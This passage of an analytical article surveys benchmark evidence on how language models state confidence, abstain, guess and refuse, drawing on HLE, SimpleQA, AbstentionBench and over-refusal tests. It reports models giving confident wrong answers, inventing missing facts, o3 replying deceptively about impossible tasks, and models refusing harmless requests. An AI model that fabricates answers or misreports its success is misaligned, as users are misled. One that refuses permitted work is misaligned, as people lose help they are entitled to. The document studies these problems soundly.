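| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57 | 52 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 44 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 86 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 82 |
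| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 54 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 84 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 49 |

Most of the figures up to GPT-5 come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The o3 figures come from Han, Lee and colleagues' *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini* (2025), and the Gemini 3 Pro figures come from AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The rest are Scale AI's results as copied in two versions of Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, one from February and one from 1 May 2026.

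Between the first and last models in the table, OpenAI's calibration error fell by 51 points, Google's and Anthropic's by 37 and Meta's by 33. But a model that always reported 90% confidence would also have improved as its accuracy rose. Its error would be 87 with GPT-4o's accuracy and 46 with GPT-5.4 Pro's. If it got 90% of the questions right, it would be perfectly calibrated.

Google's results look very similar. Its four models' errors were 3, 4, 5 and 7 points higher than the imaginary model's, so their improvement came entirely from knowing more.

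When a model is overconfident on most questions, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives an estimate of its average stated confidence. This estimate is within three points of the actual averages Han and colleagues published for each of four OpenAI models. By this estimate, average confidence fell from about 92% for GPT-4o to 82% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and from about 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for Claude Opus 4.7. It rose from about 93% to 97% at Google and from about 89% to 91% at Meta, though changes this small could be errors in the estimate.

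Rising accuracy therefore explains about four-fifths of OpenAI's improvement, nearly nine-tenths of Anthropic's, and all of Google's and Meta's. The rest is a real change, because a model that knows more would normally have reason to become more confident.

Newer models do not always have lower calibration error. On HLE's text-only questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 8.5% right with a calibration error of 73. Its May 2025 update got 14.0% right with an error of 78. These figures suggest that average confidence rose from about 82% to 92%.

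The most accurate models of late 2026 also differ widely in calibration. The top entry on Scale Labs' full leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39, slightly worse than if it had stated 90% confidence in every answer. The second had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, less than half what it would have had by always stating 90%.

### How the choice of questions affects the trend

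HLE kept only questions that the leading models of the day had failed, which makes those models look worse calibrated than they were. If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence, it will get about 80 right. On the 20 it got wrong, its calibration error would be 80 points. HLE filtered its questions in roughly this way against the earliest models in the table but not against later ones, so some of the early improvement may have come from this difference alone.

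Companies have also had access to HLE's public questions since its release, so later models may have been trained on some of them. That would raise accuracy and lower calibration error without making the models' confidence more reliable on other questions.

Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, because they make a model look overconfident when it is right. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and HLE's team partly replicated the finding, according to Wikipedia. These subjects make up 18% of the test, so the mistakes would affect about 5% of all questions at most, which is too few to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50 points.

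### The case of o3

o3's calibration error of 34 was the lowest of any model on the August 2025 leaderboard. Han and colleagues checked whether its confidence was really informative. They replaced each stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and calculated the error again.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
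| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

Random numbers were better calibrated than the confidence stated by the first three models. o3's stated confidence was about as well calibrated as random numbers. It was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, but o3's more confident answers were not clearly more likely to be right. A user could not have relied on the stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

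The ranking changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that were easy for all four models. o3 got 96.7% right, but its average stated confidence was 84% and its calibration error was 24. o1 got 96.4% right with an average stated confidence of 100%, so its error was only 4. The same tendency to state high confidence had made o1 look overconfident on HLE.

All four models stated lower confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, so their confidence seems to have reflected the difficulty of a test somewhat, even though o3's confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones on HLE. Stated confidence also depended on the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked for an explanation of the confidence score, o3 gave none, but its average confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed.

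### What calibration error leaves out

Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, so it can be low for an unreliable model and high for a reliable one. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has an error of 0 if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible error, 100, if they are all right. They add that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with a low confidence number, because some people ignore such warnings.

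A model's stated confidence can also differ from the tone of its ordinary prose and from how often its repeated answers agree. If 30 of a model's 50 replies to the question about sarin give 1938, its confidence is 60% by Nakkiran and colleagues' method, but its stated confidence might be 90% when it is asked for a number.

Training can change one sign of a model's confidence without changing the others. A developer could teach a model to state lower numbers when a prompt asks for its confidence, and the model might still write just as firmly when nobody asks. Its HLE calibration would improve, but most users would never see the difference. Reward training can also make a model's repeated answers agree more often while its stated confidence stays the same.

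The two comparisons are compatible because they measure confidence in different ways. OpenAI measured the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options, and Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement between repeated answers. HLE uses only the confidence a model states when asked. The tests also differ greatly in difficulty, so GPT-4's error of 7.4 points on MMLU does not mean that it was better calibrated than GPT-5.4 Pro, which had an error of 38 points on HLE.

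### Which view the trend favours

The HLE results don't fit the simplest prediction of the leaderboard explanations well, which is that competition makes each generation more overconfident. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became somewhat less confident while competing on accuracy. Google's and Meta's stayed about as confident as before, and only DeepSeek's clearly became more overconfident after its update.

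However, HLE gives companies little reason to change the confidence their models state. Scale Labs calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy. It lists Anthropic's newer Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy score but no calibration error, and its overview of HLE-Diamond, the newer set of questions, also shows only accuracy. So the guessing view can be right about how often models guess even if their stated confidence improves. The voting view concerns the tone of ordinary answers, which HLE does not measure.

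The results modestly favor the view that other causes matter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were on the same leaderboard with similar accuracy, but their average stated confidence differed by about 15 points, which suggests that their makers trained them differently. Nakkiran and colleagues also show how reward training can damage calibration without any public ranking, so overconfidence after preference training is not, by itself, evidence that voters wanted it. Their finding is still compatible with the voting view, because votes would also affect models through preference training.

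## Whether newer models decline to answer more or less often

Models give the confidence figures in the previous section only when a tester asks for them, but anyone can see whether a model answers. If the guessing view is right that developers select for accuracy, newer models should abstain less often than older ones. Refusals depend on other pressures, including safety policy and law, so they could become more common.

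### Early language models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (BigScience, an open research project) families. The oldest dated from 2020 and the newest, including GPT-4, from 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, answered questions about cities and about science, and did office tasks such as shortening an agenda. The researchers worded each kind of task in 15 ways and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and "avoidant".

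By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared, and wrong answers had largely replaced it. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less. The models did not reliably avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, so users could not count on them to decline tasks beyond their ability.

However, the researchers also counted output that made no sense as an answer, and this made up much of the early avoidance. Such output was common in models with no training beyond pretraining. A model that rambles when given an anagram isn't admitting that it can't solve it. Later models' avoidant replies admitted ignorance more often, though not consistently. The study is therefore good evidence that models became more willing to produce an answer, but weaker evidence that they lost a habit of saying "I don't know".

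Some of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in pairs with the same pretraining, but only one of each pair was trained further. The further-trained models avoided answering much less often and made many more errors, so later training must account for a good part of the change. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues suggest that developers wanted higher benchmark scores and models that looked diligent, and note that this training has usually penalised hedging. Both leaderboard explanations would predict this, but the researchers did not examine why developers trained their models this way.

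In an online collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found the same tendency to answer rather than decline in several models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, and in a large 2024 test of factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often declined to answer.

### SimpleQA from 2024 to GPT-5

That test was SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini guessed far more than GPT-5-mini. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and graded each reply as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, left 75%.

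A model that can answer more questions correctly needs to abstain less often, so a falling abstention rate can be a good sign. The last column of the table therefore gives unanswered questions as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Unanswered as a share of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, larger models** | | | | |
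| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 43% | 48% | 9% | 16% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 55% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| **OpenAI, smaller models** | | | | |
| o1-mini | 8% | 63% | 29% | 31% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (thinking-mini) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 67% |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 37% | 40% | 52% |
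| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 52% |

The figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini come from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card (April 2025), and those for GPT-5 come from its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Kalai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, and the other figures come from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues. The system cards give only the shares of right and wrong answers, so the unanswered share is the remainder and could be off by a percentage point.

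The three Claude models declined to answer about half of the questions they didn't get right, even as their accuracy rose. Among OpenAI's models, abstention rose with o1, disappeared with o3 and partly returned with GPT-5. It varied much more across the smaller models, going from 31% to 1% and then to 67%.

The change from o1 to o3 fits the guessing view best. It is clearer on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. If both figures are shares of all questions, unanswered questions fell from 37% to 8%, and o3 gave 17 more wrong answers for every 12 more right ones. OpenAI noted that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and said it needed more research to find the cause.

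GPT-5 is harder to explain on the guessing view, because OpenAI was still competing on accuracy when it reversed the trend. OpenAI trained the model partly to make fewer false statements, and competition evidently did not prevent that. However, the larger model, which is more likely to represent OpenAI on leaderboards, abstained far less than the smaller one.

Differences of a few points in the table mean little, because the tests were not identical. OpenAI ran GPT-5 without web search, which would have let it look up many of the answers. The earlier card does not mention search, but its results for o3 and o4-mini are within five points of those in the GPT-5 card, which were measured without search. Prompts and model versions also matter. GPT-4o left 1% of questions unanswered in 2024 and 4% in the GPT-5 card, which used a later version.

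The choice of questions probably lowered GPT-4o's figure too. SimpleQA tested each question on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one gave a wrong answer. It therefore dropped any question on which all four models abstained.

Newer results often use *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version of the test that Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made after finding wrong answers in the key, uneven coverage of topics and repeated questions. Claude Mythos Preview got 70% of these questions right, up from about 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card. At 70% accuracy, a model that declined to answer half of the remaining questions would abstain on only 15% of the total. As accuracy rises, readers will therefore learn less about humility from a low abstention rate unless they also know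 the error rate.

### The models of late 2026

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". In one version, one of the four answers was correct. In the other, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

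The table shows five of the models. Wilcox and colleagues published the abstention rates, and the shares of right and wrong answers are approximations calculated from their other scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained once the right answer was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
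| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 19% | 41% | 48% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |

On accuracy alone, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol would rank first of these five models and ChatGPT Astra last. But Sol gave about fourteen times as many wrong answers as Astra, and net scoring would put Astra first with 31 points and Sol last with 16. Both are OpenAI models, so the company's models differed in how often they declined to answer in 2026, as they did in 2025.

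Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as a mistake when the right answer is on the list. That seems too strict, since a model that can't identify the correct finding about sea ice should abstain even if it is listed. Their comparison of abstention rates with and without the right answer on the list is more damaging. Astra chose the right answer to about 34% of the questions when it was listed, but its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points when that answer was removed, so it must often have switched to a wrong option instead of abstaining. The average rise across all eight models was 5 points, and only the rises for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

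The test has its own weaknesses. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them. Offering an abstain button may make a model abstain more often than it would in conversation.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A model can fail a SimpleQA question because it lacks a fact, but some questions have no definite answer for anyone. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out a necessary fact, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern matters of opinion, events after the model's training, or things that nobody knows.

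The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A smaller language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Replies that only expressed uncertainty or pointed out missing information, such as a weight, also counted as abstentions.

Larger models were hardly any better than smaller ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention on these questions fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one and then gave a definite answer.

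The researchers also raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096. Its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The model's written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. If so, these models need training to use that information when deciding whether to answer.

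Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an open model whose makers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question after training on written examples and again after training on human preferences. The exception was questions with missing facts, on which abstention dropped sharply after training on written examples, perhaps because few of those examples had facts missing. Preference training seems to have made this model more willing to abstain, which counts somewhat against the voting view. Abstention fell after later training with rewards for answers that a program could check, which supports the idea that binary rewards encourage guessing.

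In a follow-up, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in more models. They compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions did much worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. They usually noticed the missing information in the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going. People who took a similar test spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did.

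Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained several small reasoning models, rewarding correct answers and correct abstentions and penalizing reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The models could still answer ordinary questions, so the damage from reasoning training is at least partly reversible.

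OpenAI has done something similar on a much larger scale. It gave GPT-5 impossible tasks, such as using a broken search tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the thinking model abstained on 53% of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for o3. The improvement was far larger on questions about images that OpenAI had removed, where o3 gave a deceptive reply 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. These questions resemble the training tasks, which may explain the larger gain.

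Training rewards therefore explain much of the change in how often models abstain. Abstention fell with rewards for checkable answers and recovered when developers began to reward honesty about failure. Neither finding shows how much the desire for better leaderboard scores influenced the developers' choice of rewards.

### Harmless requests that look risky

The usual complaint about refusals is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers measure it with sets of such requests, including XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024).

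Kim and Kumar (2026) report in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often worsens over-refusal, in which a model declines innocent requests. They found that having the model reason before it answers solves only part of the problem. In the open models they studied, the reasoning often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an answer that the model would have given anyway.

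Over-refusal is hard to track across generations of commercial models because leading developers seldom publish results on responsible-AI benchmarks, as Stanford HAI notes. The best series comes from OpenAI's own tests. In one that includes requests such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish, o1 complied with 86% of the harmless requests, o3 with 84% and o4-mini with 81%. So OpenAI's models refused slightly more harmless requests while they almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA, which is hard to explain if both behaviours come from one general caution.

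On a difficult set of harmful requests, the same three models stayed within OpenAI's policy 90% to 92% of the time, with no clear trend. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and responds more safely to harmful ones. If that is right, the slight rise in over-refusal from o1 to o3 did not continue, and reducing over-refusal did not lead to more harmful answers.

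### From refusals to partial answers

Refusals have also become harder to count. Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to decide whether a request was allowed and then either help fully or refuse. This works for plainly malicious requests but works badly for subjects such as biology and computer security, where a student and an attacker can ask the same question. If the model misjudges the person's intent, it turns away the student or helps the attacker.

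With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions. The training is based on whether the answer is safe, not whether the request looks malicious, and rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows. If asked about sarin, for instance, a model trained this way could say what year it was discovered and explain in general terms how nerve agents affect the body, but leave out how to make one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and considerably more helpful than o3, and that its remaining failures were less severe. It found similar improvements in controlled internal experiments, which makes it more likely that the new training caused GPT-5's gains.

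A tester who counts only outright refusals would record fewer of them after such a change, even if the model withheld the same dangerous details as before. Treating every incomplete answer as a refusal could cause the opposite error. OpenAI's main safety scores avoid this problem by measuring whether the output broke OpenAI's policy, so they do not show how often a model refuses.

Partial answers should also do better than refusals with Arena's voters, who penalized ethical refusals heavily but penalized longer ones less. OpenAI gives safety and usefulness as its reasons for the change and does not mention rankings. A company that cared about votes would have had reason to make the same change, so it does not help to tell the explanations apart.

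### A test on which GPT-5 refused more

Newer models do not always refuse less often. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RefusalBench, a test of 166 requests in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. Nous Research, which makes open models with few restrictions, built the test and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each reply was a refusal. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and harm to minors, where a refusal earns the point.

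| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (reasoning) | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

GPT-5 scored 6.3 points lower than GPT-4o, or about ten of the 166 requests. gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released the same month as GPT-5, scored lower still. OpenAI's models therefore seemed to be refusing more often, even though the company had just moved away from outright refusals.

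Some of that difference could come from the scoring. A model can lose the point if it gives a suicidal person a supportive reply instead of refusing, although most people would prefer the reply. GPT-5 might have lost a few points this way because of its safe completions. Readers also can't learn much from the test about how models handle harmless requests, because Nous chose prompts that other companies' models tend to refuse. Nous's own model came first, which is to be expected because the benchmark rewards what the company was trying to build.

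Teknium and colleagues tested seven open models with and without step-by-step reasoning. All seven scored higher with it, which is not the effect safety researchers usually hope for. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model rose from 15.3 to 34.3. The score does not show whether reasoning made the models better at recognising acceptable requests or more likely to answer harmful ones.

### Pressures on refusals

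Commercial competition generally pushes companies to make their models refuse less, since people who ask for help want to get it, but it does not push every company equally hard. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to estimate how people choose between models when some refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger shares of the simulated market, but they also refused more, which left room for weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain an even larger share.

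A strict company can therefore lose some users and keep its lead if it answers ordinary questions better. But Arena's visitors pay nothing and see two answers side by side, so their votes are only a rough guide to which product people would buy.

By contrast, safety policy tends to increase refusals, and more so as models become more capable. OpenAI treated GPT-5's thinking model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on extra safeguards as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under such a policy, a better model may have to withhold more than a worse one. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra also applies limits for users under 18 more consistently, which could raise refusals for teenagers while they fall for adults.

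Law probably matters as well. OpenAI's tests for disallowed content cover personal data and regulated advice, two areas where a company could face legal trouble over a model's answer. Stanford HAI reports that the share of organisations saying no regulation influenced their responsible-AI practices fell from 17% to 12% in 2025. But that survey covered businesses in general and doesn't show that any law made a model refuse more.

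Leaderboards may have little to do with refusals of the riskiest requests, because those requests are rare. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the Arena replies that Pasch studied. If 3% of Arena's prompts resemble those in RefusalBench, and a model starts refusing an extra 6% of them, about one reply in 550 changes. Even if each refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, the model's overall win rate falls by less than a tenth of a point. A company could accept that drop without anyone noticing it in the rankings, but refusing one harmless request in ten would lower the win rate much more.

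## Whether the behaviour is a lasting trait or a response to the test

Most of the abstention rates in the previous section come from a single wording of each test. A model that guesses under that wording may have a lasting tendency to guess, or it may be doing what test questions usually call for. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing the prompt, the stakes or the task.

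| What changes | If guessing is a lasting trait | If guessing is a response to the test |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states how answers earn credit | The model guesses about as often as before | The model guesses only when guessing pays |
| Errors cost more | Abstention hardly rises | Abstention rises with the cost |
| The task | A model that guesses at trivia also guesses about medicine or code | Guessing is common on exam-like questions and rarer elsewhere |

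A model can also keep answering despite a penalty because it is overconfident, which fits neither reading. If it is 95% confident in its wrong answers, by its own estimate it should keep answering even when an error loses ten points and a correct answer earns one. Experiments that vary the penalty therefore also need to measure the model's confidence.

### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA a second time, telling the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. The added instruction cut GPT-5-mini's unanswered share from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

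GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about six more right. That is a success rate of 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had originally chosen to answer, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

o4-mini barely changed, but it had been answering nearly everything already. It would be more revealing to tell o4-mini that errors lose points and see whether it starts to abstain, but the published results for this pair cover only the instruction to guess.

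Kalai and colleagues tested caution in four larger models. They told the models that "I don't know" would earn 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above that figure. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the credit rose. Net scores were higher with the 50% credit, which is equivalent to net scoring, than with a prompt that didn't mention scoring. Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22, GPT-5's from 5 to 18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46.

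At 75% and 90%, however, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They did abstain more, but not enough, because they were overconfident.

### From confidence to abstention

Kumaran and colleagues examined how a model gets from its confidence to a decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and ran an experiment in four phases:

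1. The models had to choose one of four answers. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its choice, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They also asked the model separately how likely its answer was to be right.
2. A fifth option let the models abstain. The prompt warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer, and advised the models to be safe rather than sorry.
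3. The researchers raised or lowered the confidence signal inside one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o behaved as if it had its own confidence threshold for answering. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, and each extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain.

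The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's confidence changed how often it abstained. Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the model's internal activity over each group and took the difference between the averages as a direction representing confidence. On 500 other questions, shifting Gemma's activity along this direction cut abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and shifting it the opposite way raised abstention to 66.5%. About two-thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence in the available answers, and about a quarter from a change in its confidence threshold for answering.

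In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was too cautious. If *C* is its confidence in per cent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about

*T* = 1.8*C* − 98

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold *T* reached its confidence *C*. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction called for an answer.

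GPT-4o's figure of 1.8 measures how heavily it weighed its own confidence relative to the stated threshold, with 1 meaning equal weight. The figure was 1.49 for a Qwen model, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. GPT-4o and the Qwen model gave their confidence too much weight, DeepSeek gave it about the right weight and Gemma gave it too little, so the models did not share a tendency to underweight it.

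Gemma's result depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that worked best. A tester who had tried only the first prompt would have concluded that Gemma tends not to abstain.

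### Models that ignore penalties

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found ten models that seemed stubborn. They told each model that a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*λ*, and varied *λ* from 0.1 to 100. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, an answer earns on average

*c* − *λ*(1 − *c*)

This is above zero only if *c* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is above 50% when *λ* is 1, about 91% when *λ* is 10 and about 99% when *λ* is 100.

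The models almost never abstained at any penalty. Rising confidence does not explain this, because their stated confidence changed little as the penalty increased. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, well below the level needed to justify answering. It made the choice that its stated confidence called for on only 26% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 62%, but its stated confidence was higher and so justified answering more often.

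Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a simple program had decided when to abstain, using each model's stated confidence and the formula above. All ten models would have lost far fewer points on HLE. The researchers conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it.

The HLE figures support this less strongly than they seem to. The program helped mainly by abstaining more. Even with its help, every model would have averaged below zero at penalties of 10 or more, worse than the zero they would have earned by abstaining on every question. Results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, support the conclusion better. Averaged over all penalties, the program improved every model's score there and left nine of the ten above zero.

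### Rewards, principles and praise

*I-CALM*, by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), is named after a prompt that asks for the model's confidence, states the score for each outcome and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and being humble. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, so a model should answer only if it is at least 70% sure. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had avoided an error.

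Three models were tested on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure ones. The share of questions each model answered depended heavily on the prompt.

| Model | Asked only for an answer | Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | Full I-CALM prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 0.2% | 45% |

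Llama 3 8B answered nearly everything with one prompt and almost nothing with another, so neither result is strong evidence of a lasting level of caution. The full prompt also made Llama's abstentions more selective. The model withheld 69% of the answers it would have got wrong and only about 20% of those it would have got right.

Zong and colleagues also changed the payoffs one at a time for GPT-5-mini. With the original payoffs, the model withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. Multiplying the penalty for an error by 100 barely changed that figure (47%), although the model should then have answered only when more than 99% sure. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 raised the figure to 78%.

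GPT-5-mini did not follow the highest-scoring policy in that last case either. If "I don't know" earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, the model should never answer. The prompt made it more likely to abstain, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

When the researchers removed the principles but kept the payoffs, GPT-5-mini answered 68% of the questions instead of 56%, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. A few sentences about truthfulness and humility can therefore change how often a model guesses, even when the scoring stays the same.

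Praise may work in a similar way. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b the same mathematics problems with two prompts, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12% to 17% of its replies when the prompt praised caution and in 4% when it praised confidence. It made four confident errors with the first prompt and eight with the second.

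Each condition had only 24 runs. If the wording made no difference, chance would split twelve errors at least that unevenly about 39% of the time. The result fits the other evidence of flexibility but would be weak evidence on its own.

Ahmed and colleagues found a larger change when they asked for scientific references. They first demanded exactly three DOIs, the codes that identify published papers, and the model supplied three in only 25% to 35% of cases. When they let it admit uncertainty instead, it responded in about 75% of cases by saying it was unsure and giving no references.

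### Why the experiments disagree

Differences between models cannot explain the whole disagreement, because three of the studies used GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues asked it SimpleQA questions without mentioning scoring, it abstained on 75% of the questions it did not get right. When Zong and colleagues simply asked it to answer PopQA questions, it abstained on only about 5% of those it would otherwise have got wrong. When Wang and colleagues tested it, it answered almost every question, even when wrong answers carried severe penalties.

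The prompts differed in how much the model had to work out. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, as do Kalai and colleagues in their example for net scoring ("hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct"). Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty, so the model had to derive the threshold, compare it with its confidence and act on the result.

The prompts also differed in how they presented abstention. Kumaran and colleagues made it option 5 in a numbered list. Wang and colleagues mentioned it in the scoring rule but then told the model to "provide your best answer". Their second version added an instruction to use confidence to decide whether to abstain, and this changed very little. But that version kept the request for a best answer and placed the new instruction after it.

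Zong and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding abstention works better than penalising errors, which would help explain why Wang and colleagues saw so little change. This cannot be the full explanation. Kalai and colleagues mostly described their rule as a reward, but the models performed about as well in a small check that described it as a penalty.

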